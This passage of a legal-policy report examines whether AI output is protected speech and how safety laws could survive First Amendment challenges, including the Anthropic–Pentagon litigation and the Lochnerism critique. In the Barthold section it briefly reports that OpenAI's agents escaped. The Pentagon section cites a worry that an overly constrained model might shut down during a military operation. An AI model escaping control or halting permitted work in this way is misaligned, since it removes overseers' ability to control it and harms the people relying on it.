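Austin and Levy would protect a program's output as its developer's speech only if the developer has "speech certainty," meaning that he knows what he has said. The developer of a traditional program that prints a fixed message has it, but the developer of a machine learning system does not. This rule is simpler than a new standard, but it would deny protection as the developer's speech even to a machine learning system's harmless political answer.

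Other writers want broader changes. According to Salib, the law professor Lawrence Lessig expects an "unthinking application of ordinary First Amendment doctrine" to protect AI outputs, and sees this as a reason to rethink the doctrine. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, agrees that current law protects AI-generated content. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control, and wants a theory that accounts for automated production and concentrated power.

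A single standard might also be too crude. Tone notes that the same system can be a search engine, a companion or an agent, and that these functions may raise different First Amendment questions. At a September 2026 panel recorded by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), EPIC's Megan Iorio likewise rejected both the view that everything about AI is speech and the view that nothing is. Sorting AI by function would require more litigation than one new rule, but it would keep courts from applying a precedent about autopilots to a case about political essays.

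### The case against special treatment

Opponents can point out that each new medium has seemed uniquely dangerous. In 1915, the Court feared that films would be "insidious in corruption," and later courts were embarrassed by how much censorship that fear had allowed. This history is a good reason to be skeptical of claims about AI's power to persuade or corrupt. It is less relevant to claims that AI could help people build weapons, because nobody ever had evidence that films could do that.

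The history of broadcasting supports a more practical objection. In *Red Lion*, the Court acknowledged that the FCC had spent 40 years choosing licensees partly by what programs they proposed to air. It dismissed the worry that reply rules would make stations avoid controversy as "at best speculative." In 1987, the FCC abandoned its fairness doctrine after concluding that the doctrine had made stations avoid controversy. Officials still have leverage over stations. In September 2025, ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show hours after the FCC's chairman threatened action over a monologue.

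A new AI standard could create similar leverage even if it prohibited viewpoint discrimination, as Procaccini and Tam's does. A company that needs an agency's goodwill may change its model's political answers without receiving an order it could challenge.

### How likely it is, and what it would change

The Supreme Court probably won't create a separate standard for AI soon. It has not extended the broadcast rules to another medium since *Red Lion*, and it repeated *Brown*'s principle in *Moody* only two years ago. In the TikTok case, it said that new technologies with "transformative capabilities" called for caution, then decided the case narrowly under an existing test. The justices are more likely to hold that some AI output isn't the developer's speech, or to find a reason to apply intermediate scrutiny, as they did in *Paxton*. Either approach would give regulators much of what they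 want from a new standard.

| Safety rule | Under existing law, if outputs are protected | Under Procaccini and Tam's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with weapons | Strict scrutiny is a serious risk | Likely to survive if the filter is as precise as technology allows |
| Ban on "harmful" output | Almost certain to fail | Likely to fail as too restrictive |
| Approval before release | Presumption against prior restraint | Uncertain, since that presumption might still apply |
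| Limits on what agents may do | Usually treated as conduct | Little change |

Even the broadcast precedents give only limited support for licensing AI models. The Supreme Court accepted broadcast licenses because radio signals interfere with one another. An agency that refused to approve an AI model would need a different reason, and it would have to show that the model was dangerous.

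## The civil-liberties case for strong protection

If courts reviewed AI regulation more leniently, officials could more easily stop dangerous output, but they could also more easily suppress answers they merely dislike. Defenders of strong protection worry most about suppression. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. A government that can decide what chatbots may say can therefore influence what those people learn, and users can't see what has been cut from an answer. Officials would rarely admit to censorship and would be more likely to cite safety, because almost everyone favors it and judges hesitate to overrule officials about danger.

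### The rights of people who use AI

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue that AI programs have no rights of their own, but that their makers and users do. They are least sure about the makers' rights. A company's choice of training data shapes its model's answers, much as a publisher's hiring shapes a newspaper. But many ordinary business decisions also affect what a company says, and the First Amendment can't protect them all. A small team that carefully designs a model to express the team's views has a stronger claim than a company whose model produces output that nobody there predicted.

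Advocates of strong protection think courts may not need to settle AI developers' rights, because readers have rights too. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience. Courts have also held that dead people have no constitutional rights, yet nobody thinks a state could ban Machiavelli's books, because living readers still have an interest in them. Critics object that no human is speaking when an AI produces text, and this argument answers that objection more directly than the comparison with a newspaper editor does.

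Users also speak with the help of AI when they edit a draft it wrote or use its research in an essay. Volokh and colleagues compare this to recording the police, which courts protect because the recording helps a person speak later, even though the video recorder itself isn't speaking.

Even under strong protection, the exceptions for defamation, fraud and speech integral to crime would still apply to AI output, and Volokh has argued elsewhere that AI companies can be liable for some defamatory output. The three writers also accept that some disclosure rules may be constitutional because AI speech is unusual. The exceptions work best for harms that the law recognized before AI existed. They do less to address the danger of weapon instructions, which often fall outside them.

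### China's draft rules as a test

In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2023), Cass Sunstein uses a real proposal to test the intuition that AI output deserves no protection. In April 2023, China published draft rules that required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibited content that subverted state power. If Congress required chatbots to reflect core American values, most Americans would expect a court to strike down the law. That ruling would be hard to justify if the First Amendment had nothing to do with AI output.

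Sunstein argues that AI has no rights, but that the people who read its output or write with it do. The ordinary tests for viewpoint-based, content-based and content-neutral laws therefore apply to AI output. Speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect when a person produces it, such as a bribe offer, is also unprotected when AI produces it.

The Chinese draft also prohibited content that promoted terrorism or violence, so it listed ordinary safety aims alongside political control. This is a strong example for anyone who fears that safety will become a pretext for such control. A supporter of safety law would answer that a judge could easily separate the two, because a ban on subversion targets ideas, unlike a ban on nerve-agent recipes.

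### Barthold's warning and its limits

Barthold compares a government-controlled model to the library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where officials remove books and replace old histories with new ones. Officials could rewrite a model faster, and fewer people would notice.

The paper's best example is Google's Gemini, whose image generator briefly drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. Users blamed Google, which changed the system. Barthold takes their anger as evidence that people already treat AI output as expression that a company controls. Barthold then asks conservatives to imagine a law requiring such pictures, and liberals to imagine Donald Trump deciding what models may say about immigration or Gaza.

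Most of the bills that Barthold examines concern children or professional advice. The paper rejects most of them but leaves some room for regulation.

| Proposal | Barthold's view |
|---|---|
| Ban on "substantive" medical or legal advice | Unconstitutional |
| Ban on false claims to hold a professional license | Allowed |
| Ban on companion chatbots for minors | Unconstitutional |
| Ban on sexually explicit chats with minors | Probably allowed |
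| Duty to refer suicidal users to a hotline | Might survive, but a duty to end the conversation should not |
| Hourly reminders to minors that a chatbot isn't human | Too burdensome, though weekly reminders might be acceptable |
| Age checks | Only when a prompt asks for material that minors have no right to see |

Barthold also accepts that AI agents might someday act with so little human direction that no developer could claim an editorial right over what they write. The public would still have a right to read the agents' messages to one another.

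The paper is much weaker on catastrophe. Barthold argues that AI will be either an ordinary tool or an extraordinarily persuasive one, and that courts should respond to persuasive AI as they eventually did to Marxism, by trusting people to judge ideas for themselves. But a recipe for a nerve agent can do harm without persuading anyone. Barthold discusses AI that tries to harm people only in a footnote, calling the concern speculative and warning that a more powerful government would give such an AI a better target. OpenAI's agents escaped four months after the paper appeared. The warning about concentrated power still deserves an answer, but the danger is no longer so speculative that a footnote is enough.

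### Political answers and official pressure

Two events in July 2025 offer some evidence of whether officials want to control what models say about politics.

On July 23, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor that breaks this rule and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

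The order demands neutrality but takes sides, since it names only one ideology as an example. Barthold concedes that the order may still be constitutional, because the government has wide control over its own speech, including others' speech that it adopts. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

The greater risk is indirect, because a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on work it pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that work. A company could cite the case if an agency demanded changes to its public chatbot, but users would have trouble challenging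 changes the company made on its own to please the government.

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the rankings might deceive consumers, and demanded records on how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and consumer protection law normally deals with false statements of fact about a product.

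Answering an attorney general's letter costs money and may make a company avoid the subject, even though the letter itself isn't a penalty. In 2025, a federal appeals court held that the Texas attorney general's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, was probably unlawful retaliation for its reporting. An AI company could use that precedent against Missouri only if it could show that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's ranking. The Missouri dispute is the best recent example for arguing that output itself should be protected, because the attorney general objected to a political answer and used a law with no mention of politics.

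### Anthropic and the Pentagon

*Anthropic v. Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) began as a contract dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

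On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and said he would otherwise declare it a supply-chain risk. He also suggested that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defense, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and called it a "radical left, woke company." Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court.

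On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and the broader bans, finding "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

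Lin asked whether the company's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment and, if so, whether the government would have imposed it anyway. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which an official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Two days after the date on the memo, the same official told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The official also warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are equally opaque.

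Lin also rejected the argument that the Pentagon was simply choosing its suppliers. She wrote that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but that a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic used the government's power to regulate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer objected that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

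The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the free speech part of the opinion, quoted in Volokh's Reason post *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation harmed the company, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the designation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorize the designation, so she didn't reach the speech question.

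The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much of the same history. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without being punished, and concluded that the government acted because the company refused the contract term. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and concluded that the public criticism had prompted the government to act. They also reviewed different actions, since Lin was considering the wider bans as well as a designation.

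On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

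### A company's speech and its model's answers

Neither court decided whether Claude's answers are speech. They considered what Anthropic and its chief executive said about AI, which the First Amendment would protect even if Claude's output had no protection. An appliance maker that criticized the Pentagon could bring the same claim. Lin expressly left undecided whether the government had also discriminated by content or viewpoint. The disputed restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic couldn't enforce through the software, so removing them wouldn't have changed what Claude wrote.

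The case is therefore weak evidence that courts must protect AI output to stop officials from punishing critics. It is better evidence that officials can use security as a pretext for punishing them, at least if Lin was right about the motive. Civil libertarians suspect a similar pretext in the export order against Fable and Mythos, which the government also justified on security grounds and issued about three months after the designations.

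The dispute also shows how speech protection could help safety. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on an AI model, and a future official might order a developer to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests. If the First Amendment protects a developer's choice of what its model will refuse, the developer could challenge that order as compelled speech. Without that protection, it would have to find a statute or property right to rely on. People worried mainly about dangerous AI therefore have some reason to support speech rights for developers, even though the same rights would make it harder to defend a rule requiring models to refuse certain requests.

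### Montana's right to compute

Some defenders of AI want protection that goes beyond the First Amendment. In April 2025, Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law. Under it, any state restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act links this right to property and free expression, on the theory that people now need computers to think, work and publish.

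Montana's test resembles strict scrutiny but applies whether or not a restriction affects speech. A state cap on computing power would have to meet that test, even though the cap has nothing to do with what a model says. Under the First Amendment, a court would probably review the same cap with intermediate scrutiny at most, which is much easier to satisfy.

The act leaves some room for safety rules. Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centers. The list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could argue that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest too. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

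The Montana act can't stop Congress from regulating AI, and a later state legislature could repeal it or write an exception to it. Because the act protects computing for "lawful purposes," the state could also try to avoid the test by making a particular use of computers unlawful. A right to compute in a state constitution, which some New Hampshire legislators have proposed, would be harder to undo.

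### Would a ban on viewpoint discrimination be enough?

A supporter of safety rules can accept most of these fears and still oppose full protection for AI output. Missouri's inquiry and China's draft rules are alarming because officials tried to favor some opinions over others. Courts could forbid that and still let legislatures regulate dangerous capabilities under a more lenient test.

In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a city may ban "fighting words," which are insults likely to provoke violence, but may not ban only those on subjects it dislikes. Justice Scalia explained that the government may punish libel but may not single out libel that criticizes the government. Under a similar rule for AI, Congress could require models to refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent, but it couldn't require them to praise the president or refuse to discuss a rival.

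This compromise would require some safety advocates to concede that the First Amendment covers AI output at least enough to forbid viewpoint discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a general-purpose model produces no speech, though users could still assert a right to receive its answers. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who defended SB 1047 against speech objections, already agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

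Defenders of strong protection reply that a rule can suppress information without taking a side. A ban on all chatbot answers about abortion would treat both sides equally but still leave users knowing less. Volokh and colleagues warn about such laws. Supporters of the compromise could respond by limiting the lenient test to answers that help cause serious physical harm, but courts would then have to keep that category from growing.

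A second difficulty is proving motive. Officials who want to suppress an opinion can choose a neutral-sounding reason, which leaves the challenger to show what they intended. Anthropic had the government's emails, its memo and the president's posts, and two courts still disagreed about the motive. A chatbot user would usually have much less evidence. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger doesn't have to prove a bad motive, because a law that restricts speech by subject is suspect on its face.

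The civil-liberties case is a strong argument against giving officials broad discretion, for example by letting an agency ban "harmful" answers. It is much weaker against a statute that lists a few weapons and describes the help a model may not give, since an official would have trouble using that statute to punish a political opinion.

### Private control of information

Companies, like governments, can slant what people learn. In February 2025, users discovered instructions for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk's company, xAI, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. If courts treated such instructions as editorial choices, xAI would have a constitutional right to restore them, and courts would almost certainly strike down a law requiring balance. Some critics see this kind of protection as part of a wider use of free speech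 law to escape regulation.

Defenders of strong protection can answer that a person who dislikes one company's model can choose another, whereas a government rule applies to all of them. The government, unlike a chatbot company, can also fine or imprison people who disobey it. Barthold argues that chatbots help people find obscure and dissenting sources more readily than large media companies do, and that liberals can support antitrust, privacy and consumer protection laws while still treating AI output as speech.

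But people can't switch away from a slant they don't notice. Users easily spotted Google's strange pictures, whereas they discovered the instruction in Grok only by asking the chatbot what it had been told. A law could require companies to publish such instructions, which would help users choose without dictating any model's output. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to most required disclosures outside commercial transactions, which would make that remedy difficult. The Knight Institute takes a different civil-liberties position and supports California's training-data law.

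## The charge that free speech law is becoming a tool of deregulation

Companies can use speech rights against ordinary business rules as well as against censorship. Critics call this "First Amendment Lochnerism," after *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. They fear that judges will again replace legislatures' economic decisions with their own, now on free speech grounds. Because nearly all of a language model's output is words, AI companies could raise free speech objections to more rules than most businesses can.

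### The bakery case

In 1895, New York limited bakers to 10 hours of work a day and 60 a week. Most bread bakeries were in tenement cellars, where sewers often leaked and workers breathed flour dust. A typical baker worked 74 hours a week. The legislature passed the law unanimously after a newspaper exposed these conditions, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York (1905)*. A state court fined Joseph Lochner, who owned a small bakery in Utica, $50 for letting an employee work more than 60 hours in one week.

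The Supreme Court ruled for Lochner 5–4. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and the majority held that this liberty includes the right of employers and workers to agree on their own terms. It found no reasonable health ground for limiting bakers' hours. Three dissenters thought the legislature could reasonably have concluded that the work made bakers ill. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected in a separate dissent that the majority had relied on an economic theory that much of the country did not share.

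Over the next three decades, courts used this "liberty of contract" against many labor and business laws, though the Supreme Court upheld about as many regulations as it overturned. Critics pointed out that the Constitution never mentions freedom of contract, and the doctrine hindered the government's response to the Great Depression. The Court abandoned it in 1937, when it upheld a state minimum wage. Since then, courts have generally applied only rational-basis review to economic regulation. *Business Licensing and Constitutional Liberty*, a Yale Law Journal article, argues that this rule has begun to weaken in the last two decades.

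### How the charge returned

In 1942, five years after giving up liberty of contract, the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect commercial advertising. It reversed itself in *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), striking down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, and set out a test for commercial speech in *Central Hudson* (1980). Justice William Rehnquist, a conservative, dissented in that case and accused the majority of returning to the era of *Lochner*. The law professor Lakier explains that critics who make this charge usually object to protecting advertising, corporate speech and other expression meant to earn a profit.

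Justice Stephen Breyer made the best-known version of the argument in his dissent in *Sorrell*, the case about Vermont's pharmacy records. He pointed out that regulators always sort speech by content. The FDA controls the wording of drug labels but not furniture labels, and electricity regulators review only companies' statements about electricity. He argued that if such sorting triggers stricter review, courts will have to apply it whenever a state regulates an industry. He warned that the decision could revive *Lochner*'s threat of "substituting judicial for democratic decisionmaking."

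Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered with a line from Holmes's *Lochner* dissent, that the Constitution does not enact the free-market philosophy of Herbert Spencer. "It does enact the First Amendment," he added. This is a fair reply to the claim that judges have again invented a right, but a weaker one to Breyer's practical point about how many laws the right would reach.

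Justice Elena Kagan pressed that point in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Illinois was one of 22 states that let public-sector unions charge nonmembers a fee for bargaining on their behalf. The Court held 5–4 that the fee violated the workers' free speech rights and overruled a precedent more than 40 years old. Kagan accused the majority of "weaponizing the First Amendment." She wrote that "speech is everywhere" and that almost all economic policy therefore touches it. The majority replied that judges must override voters' choices when the Constitution requires it.

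### Where the argument would stop

*The New Lochner* (Shanor, 2016) argues that free speech challenges to regulation could reach further than the older challenges based on liberty of contract. Liberty of contract applied to bargains, but people use words in nearly everything they do. For example, a bank robber has to demand the money, and an airline passenger has to read and accept a contract.

Some of Shanor's examples come from real lawsuits. Gold dealers in Ohio argued that a licensing law restricted speech because it applied only to people who held themselves out as buyers. A trial judge thought they would probably win, but the appeals court treated the license as ordinary economic regulation. In Washington, D.C., tour guides defeated a licensing scheme because their work consists of talking, although another appeals court upheld New Orleans's scheme the same year. A California county's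 ban on gun sales at its fairgrounds was blocked because it covered *offers* to sell.

Shanor also describes how lighter regulation can work against regulators. Over several decades, they moved from direct commands toward lighter measures, such as required disclosures. Companies generally find these less burdensome, but a rule about what a company must publish looks more like a speech restriction than a rule about what it must do.

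*Adam Smith's First Amendment* (Post and Shanor, 2015) argues that companies are trying to turn the First Amendment into "a powerful engine of constitutional deregulation." Robert Post, a Yale law professor, would limit full protection to "public discourse," the speech through which people form public opinion and so govern themselves. In his view, commercial speech has weaker protection because its constitutional value lies in informing the audience. Under Post's approach, a doctor could say anything about vaccines in a newspaper column but would still be liable for giving a patient incompetent advice.

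Applied to AI, this approach would protect an essay on tax policy that someone publishes with a chatbot's help more than the chatbot's calculation of one user's tax bill. Its treatment of a private conversation about an election is less clear, since nobody else hears the conversation but it may change a vote. One objection to Post's starting point is that the democratic theory of free speech is itself a judicial construct, based on the political theories that Holmes and other Progressives preferred. Sandefur (2011), in *The irony of Breyer's Sorrell dissent*, quotes this reply from the law professor David Bernstein.

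### Counting the businesses

In *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment* (2015), Coates, a Harvard professor of law and economics, tried to measure the change. He recorded who won in 423 Supreme Court decisions since 1946 on speech, press and assembly, and whether each case involved a business or an individual. The figures below compare the cases before and after *Virginia Pharmacy*.

| | Before | After |
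|---|---|---|
| Share of cases involving a business | 26% | 34% |
| Business cases per year | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Individuals' cases per year | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Businesses' win rate | 20% | 55% |
| Individuals' win rate | 41% | 55% |

The kind of business that won these cases also changed. Before 1976, every business that persuaded the Court to strike down a law on speech grounds sold expression, such as newspapers or films. Later winners included pharmacies that wanted to advertise the drugs they mixed.

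Coates also counted 414 federal appeals court decisions that cited *Central Hudson*, including 50 from 1980 to 1984 and 79 from 2010 to 2014. Businesses won five of the ten business cases in 2014. By Coates's account, only one of the companies that sued, an outdoor advertising firm, was in the business of expression.

These numbers show that companies use the First Amendment more often and more successfully than they once did. They are weaker evidence of what Coates calls a "corporate takeover." Coates writes that nearly half of First Amendment challenges now benefit businesses, but a business took part in only about a third of the Supreme Court cases after 1976. The Court chooses most of its cases, and Coates acknowledges that parties tend to settle when the result is predictable, which pushes win rates toward 50% whatever the law is. A count of lawsuits also can't show whether the laws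 struck down were good.

### A medical device that produces text

AI could make Kagan's remark about speech literally true of many regulated jobs. A model that does a financial adviser's work produces recommendations, and one that inspects aircraft produces reports. If producing words were enough to trigger stricter review, a company could challenge rules that nobody questioned when people or machines did the same work.

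Suppose a company wants to sell an insulin pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and injects a dose. The software aims for a level of 100 and assumes that each unit of insulin lowers the level by 50, so at a reading of 250 it injects three units. An error that turned three units into 30 could kill the patient. The FDA therefore requires evidence that the pump is safe before the company may sell it.

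The company then sells a version without the needle, which makes the same calculation and displays "Take 3 units now." The patient injects the insulin by hand. The danger is nearly the same, but the product's only output is a sentence. The company could argue that FDA approval is now a content-based permit for speech, because it applies to sentences about insulin but not cooking. It would cite *Sorrell*, which treated information as speech, and *Chiles*, which refused to treat counseling as conduct.

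The government would probably win this case. The FDA has regulated blood sugar meters for decades, even though a meter only displays a number. The patient uses the sentence as a technical instruction, the way a pilot uses an aeronautical chart. The agency can also check the dose against the patient's blood sugar without judging anyone's opinions. A court could reasonably conclude that the rule governs how the device works and burdens speech only incidentally.

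A general chatbot that gives the same answer is a harder case, because requiring approval of the whole model would also delay its answers about history and politics. Federal law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, so the FDA could limit its rule to chatbots that companies offer for choosing doses. But the agency often proves intended use from a company's own marketing, which creates another speech dispute. In 2012, a federal appeals court threw out a drug salesman's conviction for promoting a drug for an unapproved use, on free speech grounds.

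Courts could also interfere with the details of a rule that they accept in principle. Coates criticizes a 2015 appeals court ruling about POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company. The Federal Trade Commission wanted at least two randomized trials behind certain health claims, and the court decided that one might be enough. If judges reviewed approval of the insulin app in the same way, they, rather than the FDA, would decide how much testing a dosing program needs. The *Lochner* majority did something similar when it rejected New York's judgment about bakers' health.

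### What defenders of companies' speech rights reply

Commercial speech rights began as a victory for consumers. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the state's advertising ban made it hard for patients to compare drug prices. According to *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, an article in the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court, the liberal Public Citizen Litigation Group represented those patients but later supported Vermont's restrictions in the *Sorrell* case. Volokh and colleagues likewise defend speech protection for AI output largely for the sake of its users.

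This reply is persuasive against laws that keep accurate information from people, but a right to receive the wrong insulin dose doesn't help a diabetic. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) proposes that courts in corporate commercial speech cases treat consumer welfare as a proxy for the public interest, as they do in antitrust law. That standard would support testing the insulin app and weigh against laws that hide drug prices.

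Lawsuits by businesses also established much of the freedom of the press. In 1936, newspaper companies defeated a Louisiana tax that Governor Huey Long had wanted in order to punish them for criticizing him. When the New York Times reported on Coates's study, Reason's *The New York Times, a Corporation, Worries* pointed out that the newspaper's publisher is itself a corporation that the First Amendment protects.

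Coates answers by separating companies that sell expression from companies that use it to sell something else. AI developers don't fit neatly into either group. A company that sells a chatbot sells text, so it resembles a newspaper more than a drugmaker does, and Coates's distinction could help it. But when its model calculates insulin doses, the same company looks more like a medical device maker. Courts would have to consider what the model does for the customer, not just the company's line of business.

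Another reply is that "Lochner" is a label, not a legal test. Judges of different politics have used it against one another. In the 1940s, Justice Robert Jackson made a similar complaint when the Court's liberals struck down peddling taxes on Jehovah's Witnesses who sold religious literature. A judge can't use the label to decide which of two laws to uphold or to show that a particular law is harmless to speech.

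Courts do have tests that sort these cases. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court repeated that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Court held that a man who could no longer work as a registered investment adviser could still publish financial newsletters, because the law governing advisers did not cover impersonal advice to the general public. A chatbot that reviews a user's debts and income and then tells her to sell her bonds resembles an adviser more than a newsletter. *Two First Amendment Futures* (2020) argues that courts can similarly uphold many consumer privacy laws under established doctrine by treating data as a commodity and the burden on speech as incidental.

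Critics can answer that this sorting has become less reliable. *Chiles* narrowed what counts as professional conduct. After *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 ruling on an Arizona town's sign rules, industry lawyers argued that all regulation of commercial speech must meet strict scrutiny. Shanor thought this an implausible reading of a case about signs, and courts have mostly continued to apply the milder commercial speech tests. Regulation of the insulin app would therefore probably survive under current law, but that depends on judges keeping distinctions that companies have good reason to challenge.

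### The record in AI cases

Mei warns that free speech law is becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself." The results of AI lawsuits up to early December 2026 don't support a claim that strong. Judges refused to block California's training-data law in *X.AI v. Bonta* and let most of the *Garcia* suit proceed. A court did suspend Minnesota's nudification law, but only temporarily and without giving reasons. No company is publicly known to have challenged the state frontier laws on speech grounds.

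This record is short. No company in these lawsuits has claimed a free speech right to sell an untested medical or financial model, the kind of claim that would best test the fear. The *Bonta* appeal is still undecided, and two of the three frontier laws haven't taken effect. Companies can also gain from a speech claim without winning in court if legislators weaken a bill to avoid a lawsuit, though Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

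Shanor's point about lighter regulation has held up better than the prediction that free speech law would block regulation generally. California moved from SB 1047's ban on risky releases to SB 53's disclosure requirements, and companies have had the most success challenging disclosure requirements on free speech grounds, most recently in the November climate ruling.

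## Writing a safety law that survives a speech challenge

A safety law needs careful wording to survive a speech challenge, even if it uses a light form of regulation such as disclosure. Most of the wording that helps in court makes the law less protective. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can also create a precedent that makes better statutes harder to defend.

Congress may face these choices soon. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation.

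### Naming the danger

A law that applies to models that provide "information about hacking" is content-based on its face because it singles out a topic. The law could instead apply to models that can break into computers without permission, which defines them by what they do. This version would cover an agent that attacks a hospital, but not a chatbot that explains how a famous attack worked or one that coaches a human attacker. A legislature that wants to cover coaching should put it in a separate duty, because a court is more likely to treat that duty as a speech restriction.

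The law should also list the harms it aims to prevent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that American bills set high thresholds for a catastrophe, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bills all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by an AI system with little human control. European rules add "societal" risks such as large-scale manipulation. An American law that did the same would require officials to decide which messages manipulate people, and a challenger would call that censorship.

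A law with a high harm threshold would not cover an attack that kills 20 people, and it may lead developers to ignore small incidents that warn of larger ones. Legislators can make up for some of this by requiring developers to report smaller incidents, since a reporting duty is easier to defend in court than a ban.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This addresses developers' objection that their models only repeat what is in the library. But a developer can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one, because another foundation model doesn't count as a source.

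The exclusion creates a loophole if courts read "substantially similar" loosely. A developer could argue that a complete weapons protocol is similar to the 40 separate papers it draws on, even if only an expert could have combined them. The statute should state that assembling and correcting public information can count as new help.

A ban on viewpoint-based enforcement has smaller drawbacks. The statute could forbid officials to consider the opinions in a model's answers and require them to record the test results behind each decision. An official could still hide a political motive, but the record would give the developer evidence to show a judge. The main drawback is that officials couldn't use the law against AI propaganda, but a law about weapons and hacking doesn't need to cover that.

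### What a computing threshold can and can't do

The computing power used to train a model is an attractive trigger for regulation because officials can measure it without reading the model's answers, but it predicts danger imprecisely. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

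*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification on X that the total includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. Even so, SB 53 doesn't require a report on a model below its threshold, however capable it is.

The gap will probably grow. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years. The Institute for Law & AI made a similar point in comments to California's expert working group. It added that thresholds can also be too broad, keeping obligations on models that have proved harmless.

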